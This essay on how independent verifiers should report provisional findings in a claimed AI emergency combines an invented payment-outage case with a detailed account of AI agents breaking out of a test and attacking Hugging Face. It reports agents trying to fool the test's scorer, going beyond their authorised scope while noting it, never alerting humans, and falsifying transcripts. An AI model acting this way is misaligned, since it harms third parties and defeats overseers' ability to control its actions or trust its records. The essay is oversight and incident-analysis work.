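# Reporting provisional findings during an AI emergency

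## Why a verifier may have to report before it has finished

A claimed AI emergency is a public statement by a government or company that an AI system is causing serious harm, or soon will, and that ordinary measures will not contain it. A verifier is an independent body that checks whether the claim is true and what caused the events behind it. It reports to a decision-maker, meaning the government, legislature, court or company that will act on its findings. Decision-makers tend to act on such claims within hours or days, but tracing the cause of a failure in a complex computer system usually takes weeks. A verifier that waits until it is sure will often report too late to inform the vote or shutdown order.

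Claims of this kind became easier to believe in 2026. In July, AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision) broke out of a test environment at OpenAI and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Kanishka Narayan, the UK minister for AI, told Parliament in *Artificial intelligence update* (2026) that agents had got round technical controls in several incidents that summer, and that in one case hundreds of them had coordinated over several days. Narayan also said that every incident arose in testing or development, and that known precautions would almost certainly have prevented them. But Hussain (2026), in *Who's afraid of 'rogue AI'?*, reported the accusation that OpenAI and Anthropic had hyped such scares while arguing for rules that only giant companies could afford. A verifier therefore can't assume that the next claim is true, or dismiss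 it as far-fetched.

### An invented emergency

The following case and its figures are invented. One morning, card payments stop working across a country. The government announces that an AI system acting without human direction has shut down the payment network. The government asks the legislature for emergency powers that would let ministers order any AI system or data centre offline and make law by decree.

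The legislature votes at hour 48, counting from that announcement. The country has a verifier that is independent of the government and the payment companies. To get a statement to legislators before the vote, the verifier can use only the evidence it receives by hour 36. A full forensic examination of the network will take several more weeks.

Anyone with a bank card can confirm that payments have failed. The rest of the claim is what would justify the powers, and it is much harder to check.

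### Who can act as a verifier

Few countries have such a body. After the Hugging Face attack, Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI argued that no US agency had both the mandate and the expertise to investigate the technical facts. As far as they knew, everyone who examined the incident did so with OpenAI's consent, according to Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'*. Arnold and Llerena want Congress to create an equivalent of the National Transportation Safety Board, whose crash investigators can compel evidence and whose rules require airlines to preserve wreckage and records. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, took part in the outside review of the attack. It has proposed that companies log incidents systematically and open the most serious ones to deeper investigation, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root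 cause investigations*.

A verifier must be independent of both industry and states. Tech Policy Press, in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, distinguished the two and faulted the United Nations' new scientific panel for addressing neither. When a company makes the claim, independence from industry matters more. In the invented case a government makes the claim, so a state-run institute, however skilled, would be checking its own employer's claim.

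A reviewer's independence depends on access as much as on formal status. A reviewer who sees only what a laboratory selects is external but not independent, as Bureau of AI, a website on AI risk management, put it in *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*. Time pressure makes the problem worse, because the claimant holds nearly all the evidence in the first two days.

### Days to decide, weeks to investigate

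A vote at hour 48 is not especially hurried by the standards of emergency law, which is designed to move quickly. Some 90% of the world's constitutions contain explicit provisions for states of emergency, according to the book *State of Emergency* (2024). Several of them set short deadlines. Latvia's cabinet must notify the leadership of parliament within 24 hours of declaring an emergency, and the leadership must then put the decision before parliament without delay (Šulmane 2020). Azerbaijan's constitution also allows 24 hours for sending the decree to parliament, according to the *Observatory on emergency situations* of the Venice Commission, the Council of Europe's advisory body on constitutional law.

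Powers aimed at AI itself are still mostly proposals. On 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI accepted responsibility for the attack, two members of the US Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. It would let the homeland security secretary order a slowdown or shutdown of an AI system capable of catastrophic harm, according to the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026). The bill was probably in preparation before the attack, so the two-day gap shows little about how fast Congress can draft legislation. In November the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), announced a plan that would include emergency authority to stop dangerous models, and California published recommendations for a similar power. The British government rejected such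 a last-resort power in September, arguing that the country "cannot simply turn AI off", as Lloyd (2026) reported in *UK Government rejects call for 'kill switch'*.

None of the American proposals had become law by late November. Bureau of AI noticed that they all rely on standards of judgement, such as "serious and immediate danger", and that the published summaries do not specify what evidence would meet them. RAND, a research institute, found in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* that there are no clear thresholds for when an AI system's escape from control should trigger an emergency response. If the law does not clearly define the trigger, whoever holds the power has to decide under pressure, using whatever evidence is available. A verifier's early finding could be the only independent evidence they have.

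Investigation runs on a slower clock. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, gives the dates for July:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11–13 July | The attack reaches its height |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses it |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds evidence that its own agents were responsible |
| 21 July | OpenAI says so publicly |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its full report; METR and Redwood Research, another research organisation, publish an independent one |

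The full reports came out more than six weeks after the attack peaked, even though the independent researchers had the company's cooperation and about 1,300 agent transcripts, and were examining only one week of activity.

A quicker case suggests what slows the work down. According to its *Incident Report*, staff at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, noticed unusual data transfers leaving its research systems on 28 July. Cyber Daily's *Oh no, not again* (2026) reports that the institute began investigating within an hour and published its account on 4 August. But AISI owned the machines, had set the task, and had 122 runs of a single test to review. A verifier called in to examine a national payment network starts with none of those advantages, and even AISI's week is more than three times as long as the legislature has.

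Part of the delay comes from the kind of evidence required. According to *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025), investigators are likely to need logs of the agent's activity, documentation of the system and access to it, and information about the tools it used. Somebody has to preserve that material, agree to hand it over and explain it. Analysis of AI incidents also "remains nascent", according to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026), whereas aviation and epidemiology have long experience of analysing incidents.

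Decision-makers often need the slowest question answered first. In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) built a sequence of eight tests for deciding whether an AI incident calls for an international response. The first test is whether AI was a causal factor, and an incident that fails it goes no further. They allow the answer to be graded by confidence, which is sensible because a plain yes or no may be weeks away. They also argue for escalating some events, such as a developer losing control of a system, before anyone has confirmed harm. They reason that the time to intervene may be short, the harm may be irreversible, and no single party may be able to see both the danger and its results.

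### Two errors, and the effects of silence

A verifier that reports early can endorse a false emergency, whether the claimant is mistaken or has staged it. It can also cast doubt on a real one.

In the invented case, the first error would help a government obtain decree powers on a false premise. The payments really have stopped, but if the cause is a faulty software update or a criminal gang, endorsing the government's account also sends engineers and police after the wrong culprit while the real fault goes unrepaired. The political harm can outlast the outage. In *Autocratization by Decree*, Lührmann and Rooney studied sixty democracies from 1974 to 2016 and found them 75% more likely to erode under a state of emergency. This is a correlation. Countries that declare emergencies may already be in trouble, and if that trouble also weakens democracy, the figure overstates the effect of the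 declaration itself. A declaration could still plausibly contribute, because leaders frequently bring in excessive measures or keep emergency provisions after the situation has improved, according to *Pandemic Backsliding* by V-Dem, a research institute that measures democracy. France declared a 12-day emergency in November 2015 and did not end it until 2017. *Permanent Emergency*, drawing on evidence from France and Israel, argues that the difficulty lies more in forcing an emergency to end than in declaring one.

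The second error causes a different kind of harm. If an AI system is acting on its own inside the payment network and the verifier's doubts defeat the vote, the system keeps its access while the legislature argues. It could spread to other networks or destroy the records of what it did. A correct report in week six would come too late to help the people who lose wages, medicines or savings in the meantime.

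On fixed evidence, a verifier cannot reduce both the risk of endorsing a false emergency and the risk of doubting a real one. If it demands stronger proof, it will endorse fewer false emergencies but doubt more real ones. More evidence can reduce both risks, which is a reason to wait, but after hour 48 it no longer helps with the vote. It is also not obvious that the verifier should choose which error to risk, because that choice depends on how much harm each error would do and what the proposed powers permit, which are questions for the legislature. The verifier can still give the legislature an honest estimate of how probable the claim is.

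A verifier that stays silent to avoid both errors leaves the claimant's account as the only one available. Five weeks passed between OpenAI's admission and the independent review. People had believed that one or two agents attacked Hugging Face, but the reviewers counted roughly 700, as the Washington Examiner reported in *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). The reviewers also revised the common explanation of the motive. They found that the agents could already produce answers to the test they were taking, and that most were trying to learn how its automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. OpenAI had disclosed part of this at a conference in early August, so the lack of an outside report does not explain the whole misunderstanding. But anyone who legislated in July relied on an account that was wrong about the scale.

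In the invented case, if the verifier says nothing, some legislators will assume that it has found no problem with the government's story, and others that it has found one and is afraid to say so. There is a reasonable argument for silence in the first hours, when the verifier knows only what the claimant has told it. Repeating that material under an independent name would make it more credible without adding information. The verifier can avoid this by issuing a holding statement, a first notice of what it is examining and when findings will follow, without judging the cause.

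### Provisional findings, likelihood, confidence and calibration

A verifier that goes beyond a holding statement needs terms that distinguish different kinds of doubt. As a smaller example, suppose that a hospital's records system fails overnight and investigators report at noon.

A *provisional finding* is a conclusion published during an investigation and open to revision. For example, a verifier might report, "A failed software update probably brought the system down, and we will review this finding when we have read the backup server's logs."

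*Likelihood* is the probability that a stated claim is true, expressed in words or as a percentage, as in "There is an 80% chance that the failed update brought the system down." The update has already either caused the failure or not, so the 80% describes what the investigators can infer from their evidence. Intelligence agencies use likelihood in the same way. The UK Government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) applies it to events that will occur, are occurring or have occurred.

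*Confidence* is how sound and stable the basis for a likelihood is, and a verifier rates it separately from the likelihood. The hospital team might write, "Our confidence in this estimate is low, because it rests on one engineer's recollection." A verifier can report a high likelihood with low confidence, which warns readers that the figure could change a lot when the logs arrive. US intelligence analysts must explain both likelihood and confidence under ICD 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI).

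*Calibration* is the match between stated probabilities and results. Neither the American directive nor the British guidance defines the term. If investigators give each of 50 claims an 80% chance and 40 prove true, they are well calibrated. They would have been too cautious if all 50 had proved true. Calibration can only be judged over many findings, so one wrong claim at 80% does not show that a team is poorly calibrated. One in five such claims should fail.

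### Hedges that inform and hedges that protect

All four terms assume that the verifier is willing to commit itself, but many hurried official statements are noncommittal. The hospital's managers could not use a careful-sounding statement such as "A software update may have played a part" to decide whether to reinstall the old version, because it would be equally true at a likelihood of 3% or 97%. No later discovery could prove it wrong, which helps only its author.

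An informative hedge gives a probability and its basis: "There is an 80% chance that the update brought the system down, because the failure began four minutes after installation and two other hospitals reported the same fault. We have not seen the backup server's logs, which could change this." The managers then know how uncertain the investigators are and why, and can later hold them accountable for the estimate.

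Both intelligence services warn analysts against hedging to protect themselves. Under ODNI's standards, analysts should not avoid difficult judgements to lower their risk of being wrong. The UK Government objects to "might" in sentences that imply a judgement without stating it clearly.

A verifier with thin evidence can guard against overconfidence by saying that its confidence is low and naming what is missing. This is better than being vague, though vagueness is understandably tempting because a verifier depends on its reputation, and a confident mistake during a national emergency could end its usefulness. In the invented case, "AI involvement cannot be excluded" would let supporters of the emergency powers claim the verifier's backing and opponents claim its scepticism. Undecided legislators would vote knowing only what the government had told them.

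## Splitting the claim into separate questions

In the invented case, the government says that an AI system acting without human direction has shut down the payment network. That sentence contains several claims. If the verifier gives one verdict on the whole sentence, people who can see that payments have stopped may assume the verifier has confirmed the rest.

### Seven questions

A verifier can break the claim that "a rogue AI attacked us" into seven questions.

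1. Did the event happen? A payment outage is obvious, but a theft of data may leave nothing for the public to see.
2. Did an AI system carry it out? A faulty update, a hardware failure or a human intruder could also stop payments.
3. Which system was it, and whose? Ministers can't switch off the culprit until they know.
4. Did people direct it? A gang that attacks a bank with an AI agent is committing a familiar crime with a new tool. If nobody told the agent to attack, its developer or operator has lost control of it.
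5. How far did it reach? The trouble may stop at the payment network or extend to the banks connected to it.
6. Is it still going on? Emergency powers are worth more against an attack in progress than against one that ended yesterday.
7. Why did the system act? The answer helps to predict what it will do next, and whether other copies of it would do the same.

The answer to each question needs its own likelihood, because evidence that settles one question may be barely relevant to another. Some questions also depend on others. Asking which AI system was responsible, or why it acted, makes sense only if an AI system was involved. But engineers can measure the extent of the damage without knowing its cause.

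The government's sentence is true only if all its parts are true, so it is less likely than any one of them. For example, suppose a shop owner says that a former employee broke in last night and still has a key. The police think there is a 90% chance that someone broke in. If someone did, there is an 80% chance that it was the former employee, and if it was, there is a 50% chance that the former employee still has a key. The chance that the whole story is true is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5, or 36%. Each figure is at least 50%, yet the story as a whole is probably false. The second and third figures have to assume that the earlier parts are true. Multiplying figures that the police had estimated without that assumption would generally give the wrong answer.

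The verifier should publish its finding on each part, and the likelihood of the combination that the proposed powers depend on. That combination may differ from the government's wording. For example, a power to order AI systems offline could be useful against a gang's AI agent too, so a legislator may care less about whether people are directing an AI system than about whether it is still inside the network.

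### Six weeks of statements about Hugging Face

The July intrusion at Hugging Face is a good test of this method because the organisations involved made dated statements while they were still investigating. Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July. OpenAI (2026) published what it called preliminary findings on 21 July and added updates to the same page on 28 and 29 July. On 26 August, OpenAI released a summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), and a longer technical report. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), two METR staff members and Redwood Research's chief scientist, published their findings the same day in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

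The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can exploit weaknesses in software. An agent passes a task by retrieving a hidden piece of data called a flag.

| Question | Hugging Face, 16 July | OpenAI, 21 July | OpenAI, 28–29 July | OpenAI and Wijk and colleagues, 26 August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did it happen? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Did an AI system do it? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
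| Which, and whose? | Unknown | OpenAI's: GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, perhaps with others | The unreleased model is a research prototype, never meant for release | The prototype (about 95% of the agents) and Sol (about 5%) |
| Did people direct it? | Implies an outside attacker | Models in an internal test; no outside attacker | No change | No human directed it |
| How far did it reach? | Some internal datasets and credentials; effect on customers under review | Also OpenAI's own research systems | Also four accounts on four other services | 41 data-processing workers and four private code repositories at Hugging Face; an OpenAI computing cluster |
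| Is it still going on? | Foothold removed | Stopped at Hugging Face | Prototype deactivated | Agents stayed active inside OpenAI until 19 July |
| Why? | Not stated | To get test solutions | No change | OpenAI: to cheat on the test, chiefly by finding solutions. Wijk and colleagues: mainly to learn how the scorer worked |

### An AI agent, but whose?

Hugging Face stated at once that an autonomous AI agent system had driven the intrusion from end to end, and every later account agreed. The company had good evidence for this in a log of more than 17,000 events, with actions spread across many short-lived computing environments. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) sensibly attributed the finding to the company, because nobody else had yet confirmed it in public.

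This doesn't show that early claims of AI involvement usually turn out to be correct. The incident became famous because AI was responsible. An outage first blamed on AI and later traced to a bad cable would be studied much less.

Hugging Face said it did not know which model the agents ran on. It suggested either a commercial model that someone had tricked into ignoring its safety rules or a freely downloadable model without restrictions. Both suggestions were wrong, since they involved an outsider picking a model for an attack, and the real source was a developer testing its own models with reduced safeguards. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* described the first account as the victim's view, to which OpenAI later added information that Hugging Face could not provide. A verifier that lists possible culprits should leave some probability for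 one it hasn't thought of.

OpenAI did not know either. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later a security alert led it to suspicious activity on its own network, which it did not at first connect with Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's technical report, on 20 July its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with an outside service, and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them during its own response, and had also found an OpenAI server name and the same storage account. Willison (2026) reconstructed the same discovery from OpenAI's conference talk in early August in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*.

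The answer came from comparing two companies' records, and for several days the company responsible did not know that it was involved. In the invented case, the system at fault may also belong to an organisation that nobody has thought to ask.

OpenAI's first account of which models were involved was correct but gave a poor idea of each model's share. On 21 July it named the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol and described the other model only as more capable and unreleased. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) mentioned only one model in its headline. Forlini (2026) pointed out in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* that OpenAI's wording also left room for models it had not mentioned. Five weeks later, Wijk and colleagues estimated that Sol accounted for only about one agent in twenty. Anyone who demanded Sol's withdrawal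 in July would therefore have targeted the model with the smaller share.

Even the number of models involved depends on which events count as part of the incident. Two is correct for the attack on Hugging Face, although Wijk and colleagues could not rule out a small contribution from other models. On 19 July, agents running on a third model, also internal to OpenAI, broke into parts of OpenAI's own infrastructure. A verifier should therefore say which events its answer covers.

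### What "no human directed it" leaves out

On 16 July Hugging Face referred to an attacker and "the attacker's agents", which suggested that somebody was in charge of them. By August OpenAI was describing dangerous actions "that no human directed". The evidence supports this if "directed" means "ordered". According to Wijk and colleagues, the agent was told in each task to use one specified weakness in the target software and warned that other approaches would fail.

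But people had made decisions that mattered. OpenAI's staff chose the test and reduced the safeguards. On 27 June a monitoring tool picked up suspicious activity, which responders traced to agents using an improvised message board to move through the network. The on-call staff decided the test did not need to stop, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported. OpenAI later stopped and restarted such tests, and the attack on Hugging Face followed the restart.

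A verifier can avoid confusion by asking separately whether anyone ordered the harmful act, whether anyone set up the conditions for it, and whether anyone saw signs of it and let the system carry on. In the invented case, a legislator who hears only "no human direction" may assume that nobody could have stopped the machine. But if an operator had ignored a warning the week before, stricter duties on operators might do more good than decree powers.

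### How far it reached, and whether it had stopped

The known reach of the intrusion grew with almost every statement. Hugging Face first reported access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, and said it was still assessing whether the intrusion had affected customer or partner data. This careful wording let readers distinguish what the company had found from what it was still checking. On 21 July OpenAI added its own research systems to the list. A week later it added the four outside accounts. The agents had used one to relay traffic and one to store data, and had only read from the other two.

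The August technical report disclosed much more. The agents had run commands on 41 of the workers that process datasets at Hugging Face, downloaded four private code repositories, and obtained credentials for the company's messaging platform. Hugging Face had described an intrusion over a weekend in July, but OpenAI traced the agents' habit of leaving messages for one another back to May.

Estimates of reach usually rise because investigators keep finding places they had not yet searched. They can also shrink, as when Hugging Face clarified that the agents had used a customer's application on the cloud platform Modal and had not compromised Modal itself. An early figure is still best read as a minimum, and a verifier should write "at least four accounts" unless it has searched everywhere a fifth might be.

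It was harder than it seemed to judge whether the incident was over. On 16 July Hugging Face reported that it had removed the attacker's foothold, which matches later accounts of its own systems. But the agents were still running at OpenAI. According to OpenAI, they turned to its internal networks between 13 and 19 July, and gained full administrator access to a research cluster on 19 July. Hugging Face could not have known this because it did not know whose agents they were.

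A victim can confirm that an attack on its own systems has stopped, but nobody can confirm that the attacking system has stopped until someone identifies it. Even then, the first answer may be incomplete. By 23 July OpenAI had reports that all work with the prototype's family of models had shut down. It later found another version from that family still running and shut it down on 29 July, the day after telling the public that the prototype was deactivated. Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that this version was doing harm, but it would have been safer to say "we have stopped every copy we know of" than to give an unqualified assurance.

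In the hypothetical case, payments might resume by hour 30 while the system that stopped them is still running elsewhere. The verifier should report separately on whether the payment network is working and whether the system is still running.

### Why the agents did it

OpenAI used its strongest language about what the models were trying to do, which was the hardest question to answer. On 21 July, only a day after connecting its agents to the intrusion, it wrote that "all evidence suggests" the models were "hyperfocused on finding a solution for ExploitGym".

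Wijk and colleagues found that within hours of setting up their main message board, the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task. That was about two days before they broke into Hugging Face, so they had little reason to attack it just for the answers. The attack was mainly an attempt to find a way around a check on how they had obtained each flag. The agents had read the paper that introduced ExploitGym and inferred that an automated scorer would run this check. OpenAI's version of the test did not include it, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

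The evidence for this account is good but not conclusive. The researchers used AI to label the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour, and an agent could receive several labels:

| Reason found in the agent's reasoning | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution, or records of earlier attempts at the test | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
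| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the target software | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

Nearly every agent wanted information about the scorer, but nearly as many were interested in solutions or earlier attempts. The difference is clearer in a second set of labels, which gave each agent one main motive. About 60% wanted to understand or reach the scorer, and roughly 30% wanted solutions or records of other attempts. The researchers did not have time to check the labels in detail, and they warned that the two motives were often hard to tell apart because an agent might want those records for what they revealed about the scorer.

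OpenAI's own August publications differ in emphasis. The summary acknowledges that most of the agents already had the right flag and kept going because of the supposed check. The technical report still describes the models as trying to find or steal solutions. Six weeks after the attack, the published accounts did not fully agree on a motive.

The July statement had some basis, since many agents did show an interest in solutions, but it was more specific than the evidence allowed. "The models were probably trying to cheat on the test" would have been consistent with every later finding. When a verifier has little evidence about motive, it can often make a broader statement that is more likely to be true and still useful.

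### Whether the agents knew they were crossing a limit

Some July coverage went beyond OpenAI's statement. One heading in Forlini's article of 29 July read, "The AI didn't know it was hacking, it was just completing a task". The support for this came from a Hugging Face employee who had worked on the company's technical timeline. The employee said that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had made every destructive cloud request in a trial mode that changes nothing. This is evidence of caution, but it does not show that the agents were unaware of a limit, since an agent might be cautious because it had recognised one.

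Wijk and colleagues found strong evidence that agents often wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra," one agent wrote. Another noted that the attack was out of scope, then continued because its task was impossible and its peers were taking part. Ethical doubts rarely changed what the agents did, though one agent judged the activity malicious and stayed out, and another vetoed a plan to email a researcher for access to a private dataset. A search of all the transcripts found between three and six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, and none in which an agent did so.

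The check on awareness covered only 10 to 30 transcripts, and about 700 agents joined the attack, so the check supports a claim about many of the agents better than one about all of them. OpenAI published similar reasoning from its own review, including an agent's remark that the attack was "arguably unauthorized". Together, the check and OpenAI's examples make the July heading very hard to defend.

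The July coverage treated as one two findings that a verifier should keep separate. A system that isn't trying to do damage may still continue past a limit it has recognised. Clearer instructions may help if agents fail to recognise a limit. If they recognise it and continue, clearer instructions alone probably won't be enough, and their operators will need controls that do not rely on the agents' restraint.

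### What the outside investigators could see

Much of the evidence on motive and awareness comes from three people who spent six days at OpenAI over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. They began with about 80 selected transcripts and a partial copy of the message board. During the first visit, OpenAI gave them about 200 more transcripts and, late on its last day, the full message board. In their first draft, they wrote that they could not draw confident conclusions.

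The researchers asked for more complete data. OpenAI later calculated that the transcripts used on the second visit contained only about 30% of the relevant agent activity, and it supplied a much fuller set for the third. The researchers tested this set by tracing 100 randomly chosen messages back to their authors, and concluded that it included the agents behind well over 95% of the activity on the message board. On the third visit they also learned that "PHASEONE", a term that kept appearing in the messages, was the name of an agent, usually one that had coordinated hundreds of others. They had previously thought it was a stage of some project.

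Wijk and colleagues were frank about what limited them:

- They agreed with OpenAI on seven questions. The extent of the security breach was not among them, so the figures for reach come from the companies.
- They studied events only up to 13 July, which left out most of what the agents did inside OpenAI's own network.
- They could not run the prototype themselves.
- OpenAI could redact non-public information, and it capped the number of verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning at thirty. The researchers stated that, except where they noted it, no redaction removed anything important to their conclusions.
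- They took no payment, but used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models for the analysis.
- They worried that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, and acknowledged that this influenced some decisions during drafting and editing. They stood by their conclusions.

They also had to rely heavily on AI to read the transcripts, some of which the agents had partly falsified. If they could not be confident about motive after two days with the developer's cooperation, the verifier in the invented case is unlikely to be confident by its deadline.

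### Where to leave more room for error

At Hugging Face, the early answers about the agents' motive and how far the intrusion had spread deserved more uncertainty than the answer about whether it had happened. This is only one case, but there are reasons to expect the same pattern elsewhere. A victim can usually confirm an intrusion from its own records, while the evidence of its spread is scattered among organisations that may not know they are affected. In this case, the evidence of motive was the agents' written reasoning, which only OpenAI held, and hundreds of agents had overlapping reasons. An outside investigator without OpenAI's cooperation could have learned a lot about what the agents did but very little about why.

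The other questions may not be answered in the same order next time. Hugging Face could identify an AI agent quickly because it had thousands of logged actions to examine. A payment network can fail for many ordinary reasons, and the first evidence may be only that servers have stopped responding. In the invented case, whether an AI system was involved could remain as uncertain as its motive, and the verifier shouldn't be more confident just because Hugging Face answered that question quickly and correctly.

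## Estimating probabilities from incomplete evidence

By hour 36 of the invented emergency, the verifier has two pieces of evidence about the cause. The government has handed over server logs in which a particular AI system appears to issue the commands that stopped the payments. The telecoms operator that carries the network's traffic is independent of the government and the payment companies, and the records it supplied show no traffic from the accused system. The verifier has to use this conflicting evidence to estimate how likely each explanation is before the vote.

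### Starting with base rates

A base rate is how often a kind of cause lies behind events of this kind, before anyone considers the particular evidence. The verifier considers four explanations and gives each a starting probability:

- an ordinary fault, such as a failed update: 60%
- an attack directed by people, whatever tools they used: 25%
- an AI system acting alone: 10%
- an outage staged by the claimant, here the government: 5%

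A real verifier would look for such figures in records of earlier outages and would have to decide which outages to count. Governments don't blame AI every time a payment network fails, so this outage may be unusual in some way. That is a reason to start with a lower probability of an ordinary fault than the full record suggests. But if the only unusual thing is what the government saw in its logs, the verifier should not count that evidence twice by lowering the probability at the start and again when it examines the logs.

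Historical records are less useful for the last two explanations, because AI systems have rarely attacked anything unprompted and a government that successfully staged an outage would not be recorded as having done so. These figures are judgements, and the verifier's confidence depends partly on how much they affect the result.

The explanations must not overlap, and together they should cover every possibility. A faulty update written by an AI system could seem to fit two of them. This case is realistic, since during a run of American outages in November 2026 the homeland security secretary, Markwayne Mullin, suggested that AI systems able to write and change code could be contributing, as Walker (2026) reported in *Why the internet suddenly broke all at once*. Here, such an update counts as an ordinary fault, because the AI system is no longer doing anything that ministers could stop by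 switching it off. To keep the arithmetic short, this example assigns no probability to causes that nobody has thought of.

### Updating on the logs and the records

For each explanation, the verifier asks how probable the evidence would be if that explanation were true.

| | Ordinary fault | Attack directed by people | AI acting alone | Staged by the claimant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logs like these | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
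| No traffic in the operator's records | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.9 |

An ordinary fault would rarely leave logs of an AI system issuing shutdown commands. A gang might have produced such logs by using the accused system or planting traces of it. The logs would be likely if the AI system had acted alone, and equally likely if the government had staged the outage and written logs to match.

The operator would normally see no traffic from the accused system if that system had nothing to do with the outage. It might also see none if a gang had used another tool. If the accused system had acted alone, the operator would probably have seen its traffic, unless the system reached the network by a route the operator does not carry.

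The arithmetic is easiest to follow with 1,000 imaginary outages, each of which leads to the same claim:

| Explanation | Outages | Of these, with logs like these | Of these, also with no traffic | Share of the final 139 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fault | 600 | 30 | 27 | 19% |
| Attack directed by people | 250 | 100 | 60 | 43% |
| AI acting alone | 100 | 80 | 16 | 12% |
| Staged by the claimant | 50 | 40 | 36 | 26% |
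| Total | 1,000 | 250 | 139 | 100% |

Only 139 of the 1,000 outages match both pieces of evidence, and an AI system acted alone in 16 of them, or about 12%.

Bayes' rule is the general formula for this calculation. To find the probability of an explanation given some evidence, multiply its starting probability by the probability of the evidence under that explanation. Then divide by the sum of the same products for all the explanations. After the logs, the probability that an AI system acted alone is:

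(0.10 × 0.80) ÷ (0.60 × 0.05 + 0.25 × 0.40 + 0.10 × 0.80 + 0.05 × 0.80) = 0.08 ÷ 0.25 = 32%

At this stage the other explanations stand at 12% for an ordinary fault, 40% for an attack directed by people and 16% for staging. These results become the starting probabilities for the operator's records:

(0.32 × 0.2) ÷ (0.12 × 0.9 + 0.40 × 0.6 + 0.32 × 0.2 + 0.16 × 0.9) = 0.064 ÷ 0.556 = 12%

A likelihood ratio is how many times more probable a piece of evidence is under one explanation than under another. The logs are 16 times more probable if an AI system acted alone than if there was an ordinary fault (0.80 ÷ 0.05). The odds between those explanations start at 1 to 6, and multiplying by 16 makes them 16 to 6. The operator's records are 4.5 times more probable under an ordinary fault, so the odds become 16 to 27, as in the table.

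The probability of the government's explanation ended close to where it started, although the logs alone had roughly tripled it. No explanation reaches 50%, but the verifier can tell legislators that there is only about a one in eight chance that an AI system acted alone, and a 69% chance that people, either attackers or the claimant, caused the outage deliberately.

The calculation assumes that the logs and the records are independent under each explanation. That may be wrong, because an AI system skilled enough to disguise its traffic might also have been able to clean the logs. In that case, the verifier would have to estimate the probability of the two pieces of evidence together.

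### A common mistake with these numbers

Given the logs, the probability that an AI system attacked is 32%. Someone in the government might argue that it is 80%, because such logs are 80% likely if an AI system attacked. *Instruction in information structuring improves Bayesian judgment in intelligence analysts* (Mandel, 2015) discusses the same confusion in medicine. About 1% of women aged 40 who attend routine screening have breast cancer. The test is positive for 80% of women with cancer and 9.6% of women without it. Of 1,000 women, 8 with cancer and 95 without it test positive, so a woman who tests positive has just under an 8% chance of having cancer. In an older experiment that Mandel cites, 95 of 100 physicians gave an answer roughly ten times too high.

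Counting imaginary cases seems to help people estimate probabilities. Mandel gave 43 intelligence analysts brief training in breaking problems down this way with tree diagrams, and their probability estimates then agreed better with Bayes' rule. *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence* (Karvetski and Mandel, 2020) also reports that the share of analysts who always chose the option they had rated more probable rose from 53% to 83%. Mandel tested the analysts immediately after the training and had no untrained comparison group, so practice may account for some of the improvement.

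### Evidence that somebody could have altered

The government's logs are good evidence of an AI attack rather than an ordinary fault, but they cannot show whether the attack was staged. The logs have a probability of 0.80 under either explanation, so the likelihood ratio is 1. An AI system acting alone therefore remains twice as probable as staging, as it was before the verifier saw the logs. A thousand more pages from the same servers would not change this if the government could have written those too.

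If an outside company had instead stored the logs from the first minute and the government could not change them, the probability that staging would produce them might be only 0.05, the same as for an ordinary fault. The same logs would then reduce the probability of staging to about 1% and raise that of an AI system acting alone to 38%. Before relying on a record, a verifier should find out who could have changed it, and when.

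An AI system could also alter the evidence. Wijk and colleagues estimated that agents had falsified parts of at least 7% of the transcripts they studied from the Hugging Face attack. Every example they found was a small and obvious test, and the agents wrote about fooling the test's scorer, not human investigators. The researchers could not rule out subtler changes. OpenAI copied the agents' message board on 20 July, but by the previous day agents had gained access that probably let them delete or edit messages. The researchers thought significant tampering was unlikely because they had seen attempts to change messages but none that succeeded. However, they had no transcripts from that last day.

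If an AI system can erase traces of its activity, logs without any trace of it are weaker evidence that it was not involved. In the invented case, the operator's records are valuable because neither the government nor, as far as anyone knows, the accused system could change them.

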